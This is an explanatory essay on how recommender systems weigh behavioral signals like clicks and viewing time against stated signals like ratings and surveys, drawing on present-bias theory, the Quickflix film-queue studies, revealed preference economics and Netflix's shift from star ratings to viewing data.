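# Stated and Behavioral Signals in Recommender Systems: What Users Say They Want and What They Consume

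## What recommender systems record and what users tell them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as the posts in a social media feed or the films on the front page of a streaming service. Its operators have two kinds of evidence about what each person wants to see. Behavioral signals are records of what users do, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. Stated signals are what users tell the system about their preferences, through survey answers, star ratings or written instructions.

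What users do often differs from what they say they want. People save a long documentary for later and then watch something lighter, or spend half an hour arguing under the kind of post they would tell a survey they never want to see again. A platform with both records must decide which one shows what the person prefers. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to feeds, where a system that ranks posts by predicted clicks and likes treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. The main alternative is considered preference, meaning what a person would choose for themselves on reflection. Stated signals are often the closest evidence a platform has of considered preference, but people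 can give them without reflecting, as when someone taps a survey answer just to close the pop-up.

### From candidates to a ranking score

Most large platforms build a feed in roughly the same steps, starting by gathering candidate items. *Recommended Selves*, a 2026 essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, describes a filter that cuts potentially millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, though the numbers vary. X, then called Twitter, published much of its code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used it to rebuild the system. For each request, X collected roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed, and then used a simple model to narrow them down.

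Next, a larger model estimates what this user would do with each remaining candidate. It gives a probability for each of several actions (a like, a reply, a share) and, for time spent, an expected number of seconds. The model learns from what people did with posts they saw earlier. LinkedIn, for example, first trained its model on three weeks of feed records and then updated it daily, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

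The system then combines the predictions into one number per candidate, the ranking score, and sorts by it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the basic form for Instagram's feed, which is a weighted sum:

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is a predicted action, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. Instagram's working version also multiplies some groups of terms together. A final pass adjusts the order based on how the items relate to one another, for instance to keep posts by the same author apart.

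Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when user behavior and the model's predictions stay the same. X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, the model gives one post a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, for a score of 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32. A second post has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like, so it scores about 0.27 and ranks lower. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, the first post now scores 0.15 and the second 0.225, so the second ranks higher.

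This example depends on a distinction Li and Gao draw between predicting an action and setting its weight. A prediction can be right or wrong, while a weight is the platform's judgment of what the action is worth. Even if a model predicted every like and reply perfectly, the platform would still have to decide how much each is worth.

Platforms settle much of the weighting by experiment. Meta's engineers tune Instagram's weights with an automated search on live traffic for values that improve a few top-level metrics. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visitation and retention, where retention means whether users come back over a day, a week or longer. User behavior can therefore influence recommendations through both the predictions and the choice of weights.

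### The signals

Platforms call the behavioral signals they count as use "engagement": clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Some platforms divide these signals finely. Instagram separately predicts whether a user will tap the comment button and whether they will comment, and whether they will tap the share button and whether they will choose someone to send the post to. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. LinkedIn counts a "long dwell" when a member stays on a post beyond a threshold that varies by post type.

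| Signal | Kind | When the user gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Click or tap | Behavioral | Before seeing the whole item |
| Time spent | Behavioral | While reading or watching |
| Like, comment, share | Behavioral | During or soon after |
| Save, queue | Behavioral | Beforehand, for a later occasion |
| "Not interested" button | Stated | On seeing the item |
| Rating | Stated | Usually afterwards |
| Survey answer | Stated | When the platform asks |
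| Written instruction | Stated | Beforehand, for everything to come |

None of these signals measures only how much someone wants an item. A like depends heavily on who gives it. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer would like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking posts, so the prediction largely reflects the viewer's habits.

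Replies are even harder to interpret. Li and Gao class them as slow, effortful responses because a person has to read the post and compose something. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat all of it as desire for more. A person may put real thought into a reply and still be objecting to having seen the post at all.

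Saving a film or adding it to a queue is behavior, but it can be as reflective as a statement because the user is choosing something for later. It leaves a record just as a click does, and Instagram's ranking score treats a save as a form of engagement, like a like. But a queue also works much like an instruction. At Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, each customer kept an ordered list, and the company mailed the highest available title whenever a disc came back. If a platform finds that queues and viewing disagree, a rule of trusting behavior over words cannot settle which one to follow, because both are behavior.

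Stated signals can also be part of the same weighted sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a press of "not interested in this tweet". That press is a stated signal, but the model predicts it like any other action. Platforms can do something similar with surveys by using a survey model, which predicts how a user would answer a question about an item they were never asked about.

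Written instructions are the newest entry in the table. In *Bonsai* (2025), a research system for social media feeds, a language model reads each post against the user's description of what they want, decides whether to include it and gives it a priority. The system then scores posts for relevance, recency and popularity and adds up the scores using weights the user has chosen. X and Instagram also use weighted sums, but they choose the weights themselves.

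### Should options, want options and three gaps

Much of the evidence on disagreement between signals relies on the distinction between "should" and "want" options in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), a study of Quickflix customers' rentals. A should option, such as a demanding documentary, brings most of its benefit later, while a want option, such as an action film, brings most of its benefit immediately. Other researchers have used pairs like virtue and vice, or utilitarian and hedonic, for much the same contrast.

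The definition of a "should" option concerns only when the benefit arrives, so the label isn't praise. "Want" and "should" are also two ends of a scale. When Milkman and colleagues had volunteers rate 500 films separately on each quality, the two ratings were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.22), so many films have some of both qualities or little of either. The label also depends on the person. Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out in *Intertemporal Choice* that exercise is a chore with delayed benefits for most people but an immediate pleasure for a few, who may well do too much of it. Similarly, a three-hour war documentary is a want option for someone who loves military history.

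Writers on recommender systems often speak of "the" gap between what people want and what they do. There are at least three.

A person may plan to watch one thing and then watch another, such as by queuing a documentary on Monday and playing an action film on Friday. Both signals are behavioral. The person chose from the same options each time, first for later viewing and then for immediate viewing.

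The gap between answer and act appears when someone says one thing and does another, and it need not involve a change over time. A person may answer to look good, or may reply to a post purely to dispute it. Studies of this gap also compare different things. Stanford HAI describes a study in which 715 X users filled in a questionnaire about 19 general values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers compared the users' feeds with the results. The users were not asked about particular posts. Milli and colleagues took the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant and asked, for each one, whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. But the browser extension that collected the tweets hid them from view, so participants could not like or ignore them in the ordinary way. The study therefore compares people's answers with a selection based on predicted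 acts, which is close to the gap between answer and act but not quite the same.

People's later judgments can conflict with what they did, as when someone watches a film to the end and then wishes they had not. This judgment is better informed than a plan, because the person now knows what the film was like. But regret is weak evidence of a lapse in self-control, because the person may have chosen a bad film on the strength of a good trailer.

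A finding about one of these gaps cannot be applied to the others without further argument. The theory in the next few paragraphs covers only the gap between what people plan and what they do, though people often cite it for all three.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to what comes now over everything that comes later. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the standard formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and economists later applied it to a single person over time:

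U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

U is the total value of an option as the person sees it now. The benefit felt now is u₀, the benefit one period later is u₁, and so on. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience and compounds with each period of waiting. The factor β (beta) applies once to each future benefit. Both lie between 0 and 1. If β is 1, there is no bias toward the present, and a person who ranks one film above another for next Friday will still rank them that way when Friday comes, if nothing else changes.

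When β is below 1, the ranking can reverse. The following example uses β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the values Laibson (2018) uses in lecture slides to build intuition. A documentary gives 2 units of benefit while it plays and 6 later, and an action film gives 5 while it plays and 1 later.

| | Planned ahead | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
| Action film | 0.5 × (5 + 1) = 3 | 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

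When the person fills the queue, all the benefits lie in the future, so β halves them all and the documentary scores higher, 4 to 3. On the night, the pleasure of watching is immediate and counts in full, while the later benefits still count for half, so the action film scores higher, 5.5 to 5. This change in ranking between planning and watching is called a preference reversal.

The reversal in this example requires a fairly strong present bias. Choosing the documentary means giving up 3 units now for 5 later, so the action film wins on the night only if 3 is more than 5β, which requires β to be below 0.6. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which pools 86 studies, estimates β at 0.75 on average for non-monetary rewards and 0.94 for money. At 0.75, the documentary would still win on the night, by 6.5 to 5.75. A typical person would switch to the action film only if the two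 films were more closely matched, which suggests that present bias should change some viewing choices and leave many unchanged.

People with the same tastes can also build very different queues, depending on whether they foresee the reversal. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know they will be tempted. A naive user fills a queue with documentaries, expecting to watch them. A sophisticated user might leave them off because they would waste a slot, or might rent only documentaries so that there is no action film at home.

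The arithmetic assumes that both films' benefits are known in advance, can be measured in one unit and stay the same between Monday and Friday. The formula yields two rankings by the same person and gives no basis for treating Monday's as the true one. In a footnote, O'Donoghue and Rabin call welfare comparisons for people whose rankings change in this way "in principle problematic". They still favor a long-run perspective, roughly what a fully informed person would wish now about their own future behavior. They present this as the natural view in most situations, which is a judgment added to the model. Ericson and Laibson are more cautious. They prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies that the behavior is a mistake, and they list the right standard of welfare among the field's open questions.

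They also show that present bias is only one possible reason people choose differently for now and for later. Resisting a temptation may take effort, a promised benefit might never arrive, or people may misjudge how long a wait will feel. Circumstances also change. On Ericson and Laibson's definition, a person who skips the gym with a twisted ankle has not been inconsistent, since the earlier self would have agreed to rest in that case. Similarly, someone who queued a documentary on Monday and later came home exhausted may have picked the film they would have chosen on Monday for such a night. The platform's log would contain the same two entries if the person had instead given in to temptation.

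## Film queues: what people plan to watch and what they watch first

Researchers cannot use a viewing log alone to separate the effect of temptation from that of a tiring day, but an experimenter can at least control when people choose. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, did this with films, having each person pick three from a list of 24 to watch on three different days. The list had 14 highbrow films, such as *Schindler's List*, and 10 lowbrow ones, such as *Speed*.

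*Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008), a review of research on want and should options, describes an experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, picked three films at the start, while the rest picked each film on the day they would watch it. Those who picked on the day chose significantly more lowbrow films.

The economist Ben Bushong's lecture slides, *Applications of Present Bias* (Bushong, 2022), and the psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010) give different figures for the exact shares. They also differ on the first film and the time between viewings.

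| Share choosing a highbrow film | Bushong | You Are Not So Smart |
|---|---|---|
| To watch the same day | 34% | 44% |
| For the second viewing | 63% (7 days later) | 63% (2 days later) |
| For the third viewing | 71% (14 days later) | 71% (4 days later) |

In both accounts, fewer than half chose a highbrow film for the same day, and about seven in ten chose one for the last day. Present bias predicts this pattern, but two other factors could explain part of it.

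A taste for variety could explain some of the extra highbrow films people picked when they chose three at once, but not why they scheduled those films for later. Read and colleagues expected people who chose three films at once to pick a more mixed set than people who chose one at a time, and they found this. Someone who would choose a comedy on any single night may still add a drama to a set of three.

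The other explanation is that people know how they feel tonight but not how they will feel next week. Suppose someone is tired three evenings in five. A demanding film is worth 10 to them when they are fresh and 2 when they are tired, while a light film is always worth 5. A week ahead, they should choose the demanding film, which is worth 5.2 on average. On the night, they should choose the light film if they are tired. Their choices would look like preference reversals even though they have no present bias. Bushong similarly asks whether uncertainty about future preferences could explain the result of a companion study of food.

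Read and colleagues also ran the experiment with lottery tickets, where people chose between instant-win tickets and tickets for a prize draw, and their predictions held again. Tiredness is a poor explanation for this result, since neither kind of ticket takes effort to enjoy. Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that delay itself changes what people choose. However, they compare groups, so they cannot show that any one person made a plan and then dropped it. Read and colleagues ended by asking whether choices made in advance or on the day are closer to what people "really" want, and left the question open.

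### The Quickflix records

Milkman and colleagues used rental records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, to compare what the same people planned to watch with what they watched first. They studied the 4,474 customers on its most popular subscription, who rented 101,545 DVDs between March 1 and June 30, 2006. These customers paid a flat monthly fee, could have three discs at home at a time and never owed late fees. They kept each disc for 12 days on average. The order of a customer's queue shows what they planned to watch first, and the return dates roughly indicate what they did watch first.

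To place each film between "should" and "want", the study used ratings from 145 American volunteers, who each scored 60 films from 1 to 7 on both qualities after reading the descriptions on Netflix's website. The researchers subtracted the want rating from the should rating to get each film's should-minus-want score. About nine people rated each of the 500 films that Quickflix also stocked. The raters agreed only loosely about individual films, but averaging their answers gave a reasonably stable score, with an estimated reliability of 0.70.

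The vast majority of the 17,258 films in Quickflix's database had no ratings. Milkman and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a film's score from features such as its genre, age, official classification and average customer rating, and used its predictions for the whole catalog. Being a documentary raised a film's score by 1.9 points and being a drama raised it by 0.5, while being a horror film lowered it by 1.0 and being a comedy lowered it by 0.8. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, had the highest score.

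These scores are crude. The features explained 44% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, and two documentaries of the same age and classification get nearly the same score even if one is gripping and the other is dull. The volunteers, who were 25 years old on average and 70% women, were also not the people renting the films. They could earn a bonus for answers close to the group's average, which rewarded guessing how other people see a film.

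To check whether the bonus had influenced the results, Milkman and colleagues paid five research assistants a flat fee to rate the same 500 films, and the main results hardly changed. Random error in the scores is also more likely to hide a pattern than to create one. The crude scoring therefore casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its existence.

### How much longer, and how often out of order

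Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. Milkman and colleagues compared rentals by the same customer, allowing for things like the film's length and the day of the week it shipped. A film one standard deviation closer to the "should" end of the scale stayed out about 2% longer, or about six hours on a 12-day rental.

Even films at opposite extremes of the scale differ fairly little in how long customers keep them. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* estimates that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer, or about 1.5 days, than *Alien vs. Predator*, a science fiction thriller with one of the lowest scores in the catalog. Nearly all the films people rented fell well inside those extremes, and customers kept a typical highbrow film only a few hours longer than average.

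The genres also fit the theory less neatly than the overall result does. In a second analysis, the researchers predicted holding time directly from a film's features. Features that raised a film's should-minus-want score tended to lengthen the time customers kept it (a correlation of 0.53). As expected, customers returned comedies, romances and science fiction slightly sooner and kept dramas slightly longer. But neither the documentary label nor the action label made a statistically significant difference, although documentaries and action films are the paper's standard examples of should and want films.

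Customers kept foreign films about 5% longer, the largest genre effect, yet the volunteers had not rated foreign films significantly closer to the should end. Part of the reason customers kept them longer may be that they take effort to watch. In the comments on *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004), a blog post about unwatched rentals, one reader says that slow art films with subtitles seem wearying at home, and that at the end of a long day they often reject subtitled classics for something bloody. Effort makes a film less enjoyable now, which fits half the definition of a should option, but it does not show that the viewer expected the other half, a later benefit.

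Holding time is only indirect evidence that people put a film off. Milkman and colleagues tested for preference reversals more directly by looking at pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, where the film shipped first also ranked higher in the queue. They kept only the 11,964 pairs in which the second film should have arrived before the first was back at Quickflix, and counted a reversal whenever the customer returned the second film before the first.

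Customers reversed the order 13.3% of the time when the film shipped first was the more "should" of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the more "want" of the two. After adjusting for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points.

Customers moved the lighter film ahead of the heavier one in about 800 pairs and the heavier film ahead of the lighter one in about 670. Most reversals therefore probably had little to do with whether a film was good for the viewer. A customer's partner may have wanted to see the other disc, or a friend may have recommended it. A platform that treated every reversal as a lapse of self-control would often be wrong.

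The true effect of having both films at hand may be larger than estimated. Some customers in the sample had already watched the first film, or mailed it back, before the second arrived, so they could not reverse the order. The researchers did not know how long discs spent in the mail and assumed one day, which was almost certainly too short. Assuming a longer time gave a larger effect but risked selecting films that people tend to keep longer, so they kept the more cautious one-day estimate.

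Another of Farrell's readers points out that people can put a light film at the top of the queue just before the next disc ships. The final order may then reflect both a plan and an impulsive choice for the near future, which would make the gap between what people plan to watch and what they watch look smaller than it is.

Milkman and colleagues also ran the holding-time analysis separately for each of 3,915 customers. Of these, 55% tended to keep films with higher should-minus-want scores longer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the scores were unrelated to holding time. The figure was also 55% in the analysis of out-of-order returns, which covered the 818 customers with enough reversals to analyze.

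They read too much into these figures by using them to gauge how many customers show present bias. The average customer in the holding-time analysis had about 26 rentals, few enough for chance to push the result either way. The 55% would therefore include some customers with no real tendency to put off highbrow films and miss others who have one. Across so many customers, the tilt is too large to be chance, but the records cannot reliably show which individuals are putting off highbrow films.

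### Liking a film, or waiting for the right mood

Quickflix recorded when a disc left and when it came back, but not when anyone watched it. A customer might watch a film on the first night and return it a week later, or send it back unseen. People might also keep a film because they liked it and wanted to watch it again or lend it to a friend. If they like highbrow films more, they would keep those films longer even without procrastinating.

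Milkman and colleagues measured a film's popularity by how often customers rented it. Films closer to the should end were slightly less popular, but controlling for popularity made no real difference to the results. Among the 200 most popular films, the effect on holding time was over 30% larger.

Popularity is a weak measure of liking, since a film can have a small audience that loves it. The second analysis of holding time also included customers' average rating of each film, which is a better measure, and the rating did not predict how long people kept a disc. Liking therefore explains the overall pattern poorly, though it may explain some cases. For instance, customers kept music films about 3.5% longer, even though the volunteers had not rated these as especially "should" films, and people might well play a concert more than once.

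Mood is a more serious alternative explanation for why customers keep some films for weeks. A person may rarely feel like watching a film about the Holocaust but be glad to have one at home when the mood comes. Keeping the disc would then be a sensible use of one of the three slots. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose when to watch it option value.

Milkman and colleagues answer that customers changed with experience. They argue that people would have no reason to wait less as they got used to the service if waiting for the right mood were the best policy, whereas people who were procrastinating might notice and try to stop. Customers with an average number of rentals since January kept a film 2.1% longer when its score was one standard deviation higher, compared with about 1.3% longer for customers one standard deviation above that average. The newest customers seemed to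 learn fastest. Customers did not start avoiding highbrow films as they gained experience, so the shorter delays did not come from giving up on those films.

The evidence that individual customers learned is weaker than this suggests. The main analysis pools all customers, so some of the difference could come from heavy renters who had never put off highbrow films much. Analyzing each customer separately avoids that problem. Among 1,900 customers with more than 20 rentals, the extra delay for highbrow films shrank with experience for 51.4%. Milkman and colleagues report this as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a standard binomial test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if both outcomes were equally likely. For films returned out of order, the effect of experience was not statistically significant,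 though that test had less data.

Even if customers did learn, they may have learned to manage their rental slots rather than to control themselves. Someone who keeps a war documentary for the right evening may find that such evenings come once a month, and that the disc fills one of three slots until then. They might then order such films closer to a free weekend or return them sooner. One of Farrell's readers arranged the queue so that no more than one "virtue" film was at home at a time. This could be a defense against procrastination or just good management of three slots, and the rental records would look the same in either case.

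The learning result is therefore evidence against the idea that customers knew their future moods perfectly from the start and saw no reason to change. Customers may still have waited for the right mood and got better at predicting it.

The researchers also asked renters directly. In an online survey, 121 people said why they had, at some point, rented a should film before a want film but returned the want film first. They chose from three explanations:

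| Explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The want film was more appealing when the moment came | 64.5% |
| They were keeping the should film until they were in the mood | 31.4% |
| They liked the should film so much that they held on to it | 4.1% |

This is more evidence against liking as the main explanation. Milkman and colleagues also count the most common answer as support for present bias, but it fits the mood explanation almost as well, since someone who was tired that evening could truthfully give it. No answer in the survey separated the pull of immediate pleasure from a change in circumstances. Nearly a third of respondents chose the mood explanation outright, a large share for an explanation the researchers believed they could rule out. They note that some of these people may have been bad at forecasting their own moods.

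Present bias probably explains some of the Quickflix pattern. Read and colleagues' experiments give an independent reason to expect it, and the small effects are consistent with a bias that changes only close decisions. Some customers were probably also saving films for a suitable evening, but the data do not show how many.

### Groceries, magazines and streaming watchlists

*Want-Should Conflict*, a 2015 review by Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues, relies on the same two studies for films in its section on choosing for now or later, and adds research on grocery and magazine purchases.

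The grocery study, also by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, used orders from an online grocer. When customers ordered further ahead of delivery, their baskets held a larger share of "should" items, such as fruit and vegetables, and a smaller share of "want" items, such as ice cream. This is a useful check because the researchers did not have to guess when people consumed anything. But people may have different reasons for placing rushed orders than early ones, such as having run out of ice cream.

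In the magazine study, Oster and Scott Morton compared prices for about 300 American magazines. They found that a newsstand copy cost more, relative to a subscription, for leisure magazines than for investment magazines. This makes sense if people plan to read investment magazines but pick up leisure magazines on impulse, and publishers price accordingly. The prices are weaker evidence of what subscribers went on to read, since subscribers can leave an investment magazine unread, just as renters can leave a DVD unwatched.

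Plans may also make a queue hard to interpret by affecting later choices. In experiments described in Milkman and colleagues' 2008 review, Khan and Dhar let people choose a film, a magazine or a snack to enjoy right away. Some believed this was their only choice, while others believed it was the first of several similar choices. Those who expected more choices picked fewer virtuous options. Khan and Dhar explain that people feel less guilty about indulging now if they expect to do better next time.

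If that is right, saving documentaries to a list could make it easier for a person to watch a comedy tonight. The list and the viewing record would then not be independent evidence of what the person prefers, because saving the documentaries would be part of the reason the person chose the comedy.

A queue can also change what people watch even if they never follow it exactly. One of Farrell's readers reported watching far more classics and foreign films after joining Netflix, although those discs sat around longer than the fun ones. For that person, the delay mattered less than the shift toward films they had planned to see. Holding times alone would not show this shift, because they don't measure what the customer would have watched without a queue.

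Streaming removes some of the limits that kept a DVD queue close to actual viewing. A Quickflix customer had at most three discs to choose from on a given night, and an unwatched documentary took up one of those three places. On a streaming service, saving a film doesn't use up a limited place, and the rest of the catalog is still available when the user sits down to watch. You Are Not So Smart describes people who save hundreds of films they think they will watch one day, and explains the habit using Read and colleagues' experiment.

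The gap between plan and viewing could well be wider in those conditions, but we can't estimate it from Quickflix's 2% figure. An unwatched film on a streaming list is also harder to interpret than a disc on the shelf. The person may be putting it off or waiting for the right evening, or may have lost interest or forgotten saving it.

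## The case for trusting behavior

People who favor ranking by behavior hold that what people watch, read and click is the best evidence of what they prefer, and that a star rating or survey answer should not overrule it. They reason that someone may save a film and never play it for several reasons, but that when the same person plays a comedy to the end, there seems to be less to explain, since they picked it from everything on offer that night and stayed with it.

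### Revealed preference in economics

Economists worked out this principle before recommender systems existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that assumed nothing about what goes on in a buyer's mind. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) call his idea, revealed preference, one of the most important concepts in economics.

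Suppose a shopper spends $20 on two cinema tickets at $8 each and one magazine at $4. The same $20 would have bought one ticket and three magazines, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket over the second. Samuelson added the condition that a consistent shopper never buys the second basket when the first is affordable. If tickets fall to $6 and magazines rise to $5, the first basket costs $17 and the second $21. A shopper who now buys the second has broken the condition, and an economist can check all of this from receipts.

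People who say that choices reveal preferences make claims of different strengths. For some economists, preferring A to B means choosing A when B is available. Others treat choices as good but fallible evidence of a preference. Welfare economists often also assume that what people choose is best for them, an assumption that Dalton and Ghosal attribute to the standard approach. To say that its feed matches what users want, a platform that ranks by predicted clicks need only assume that choices are good evidence of preferences. To say that the feed is good for users, it must also assume that people choose what is best for them.

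Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the doctrine of revealed preference against economists who want to test their models on brain data. They argue that a new theory built on evidence other than choices can be tested on choices if it predicts new behavior, and is a "vacuous" change if it doesn't. They also describe welfare analysis that departs from people's choices as "a form of social activism", because it is meant to persuade people to change their preferences or someone in authority to intervene. Applied to feeds, the first argument implies that a survey answer matters only if it helps predict what the user will do. The second implies that an engineer who demotes comedies for the members' own good is imposing a taste on them.

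The blog post *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 Years On* (2015) objects that choices mix preferences with beliefs. Its example is the standard equation for asset prices, p = E[mx]. The price p is the expected value of m times x, where m reflects investors' preferences and x reflects what they expect the asset to pay. A change in either can raise the price, and the price alone doesn't show which one changed. Similarly, a viewer who stops playing documentaries may have lost interest in them or may expect the ones on offer to be dull. The post adds that measuring welfare from choices requires deciding how to combine them across people, which is a value judgment.

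Economists also have to decide what the options were. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) defends the theory but concedes that its supporters need some appeal to people's mental states to describe the options. Someone who queues a documentary and then skips it after a hard day is inconsistent only if watching it when exhausted counts as the same option as watching it when fresh.

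### What behavior has over answers

People can give a film five stars or tell a survey that they love documentaries in seconds, but watching a documentary takes two hours they could have spent on something else. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, says that researchers who study choices commonly treat revealed preference as the "gold standard" and stated preference as a last resort, an assumption Hawkins questions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, extend the argument from time to money. Netflix members pay by the month and can easily cancel, so the two executives reason that maximizing revenue is roughly the same as maximizing the value members get.

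When people give something up for a choice, that is evidence that they meant it, but they may still have weighed it badly. Some of what a viewer gives up by watching is lost later. Suppose one more episode brings 3 units of pleasure now but takes away 3.5 tomorrow through lost sleep. With β at 0.75, the viewer counts the lost sleep as about 2.6 and keeps watching. A day earlier, the same viewer would have preferred to stop, because both the pleasure and the lost sleep would have been in the future and β would have reduced them equally. The argument is also much stronger for a finished film than for a tap on a headline, which takes almost no time or effort.

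People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. They may want to look good to an interviewer or just to themselves. Netflix's Carlos Gomez-Uribe told Wired, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that many people say they often watch foreign films and documentaries but in practice do not. The same remarks describe many ratings as "aspirational". Viewing behavior is less prone to this bias, because few people would watch a whole film alone at home just to seem cultured.

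How much people shade their answers depends on the question. When asked "How often do you watch documentaries?", people are tempted to flatter themselves, and they also have to rely on memory. They have less reason to pretend when asked "Do you want more films like the one you just finished?", especially if the answer is private and will change their own recommendations. Gomez-Uribe's remark about foreign films concerns the first kind of question. People can also act to impress others, as when they share an article with their friends without having read it.

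Behavioral data is also plentiful and up to date. In 2015 Netflix's 65 million members streamed more than 100 million hours a day, and the company recorded when and on what device they watched, and which recommendations they had passed over. Viewing also reflects changes in taste that a rating from years ago would miss. Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, told Cablefax that Netflix's algorithms balance what someone watched yesterday against what they watched last week. The people who rate most may also be unusual. One commenter on a 2017 Variety report, who had rated over 8,000 titles, said they don't stream much at all.

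Netflix, though, had plenty of ratings. Yellin told Variety that the company had at one point collected over 10 billion and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. Viewing records have a more serious problem, which more data cannot fix. Netflix's recommender influences about 80% of the hours people stream, so the records reflect both what members like and what Netflix showed them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a strong feedback loop, in which Netflix recommends heavily watched titles to many members, who then watch them. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes a model, built by the marketing scholar Guy Aridor with Netflix researchers, that tries to separate a title's own appeal from the effect of recommending it.

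Defenders of behavior also dispute that choosing light entertainment is a lapse. Gomez-Uribe's example was *Schindler's List*, which people rate highly but may not want "on a Wednesday night after a long day at work". Rest is a benefit, and viewers know how tired they are when they sit down to watch, which they could not know when they filled the queue. The later benefit of a should option also depends on attention, and someone who dozes through a documentary will learn little from it. A want option can therefore be the better choice by the viewer's own standards, even if they would queue the documentary again tomorrow.

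Tiredness justifies a viewing choice on a particular evening better than it justifies a habit. If someone is tired three evenings in five and never plays the documentary on the other two, tiredness cannot fully explain the choice. A platform could check whether the same person watches heavier films on Saturday mornings, but only if it offers them then, and a system that has learned mostly from weeknights may not.

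### From stars to viewing at Netflix

When Netflix mostly mailed DVDs, star ratings were its main evidence that a member had watched a film. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

A year later, one team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by blending 107 algorithms. In *Big & Personal* (2013), the Netflix engineer Amatriain says the company used the two best of these. It never adopted the final winning entry, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work and the company's focus had moved beyond predicting ratings. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* links the decision to streaming, which called for different recommendations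 than DVD rental did.

Amatriain gives a simple version of the ranking score that Netflix could use instead:

score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b

Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating the model expects user u to give it, and b is a constant. A learning algorithm sets the two weights using examples from past data, aiming to put the titles a member is most likely to "play and enjoy" at the top. The predicted rating counts only as far as it helps with that aim. If the examples are plays, a film that someone would rate five stars but never start gains little in the ranking from its high rating.

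By 2015 Netflix was choosing between versions of its system by randomly assigning members to them, usually for two to six months, and comparing hours watched and cancellations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tend to prefer the list that looks more relevant, which includes the original British series, but the list that relied more on popularity did better in tests. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that one of them could not tell which of two rankings made for his own account was better.

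Cancellations provide evidence slowly. Netflix treats a difference between two groups as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If half the members in each group stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.9 million members per group, because 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) must be no more than 0.001, where n is the number of members in each group. Netflix therefore also relies on hours watched, which it found to be strongly correlated with retention. But this correlation does not show that every extra hour is valuable.

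Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also say that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better. This is good evidence that people are poor at designing a home page, but much weaker evidence about whether they can tell which films they enjoyed.

In March 2017 Netflix announced that it would replace star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) quotes Yellin's hypothetical example of a member who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said. He told Variety that members did rate documentaries above silly films but watched the silly films more, so Netflix had made ratings less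 important than behavior.

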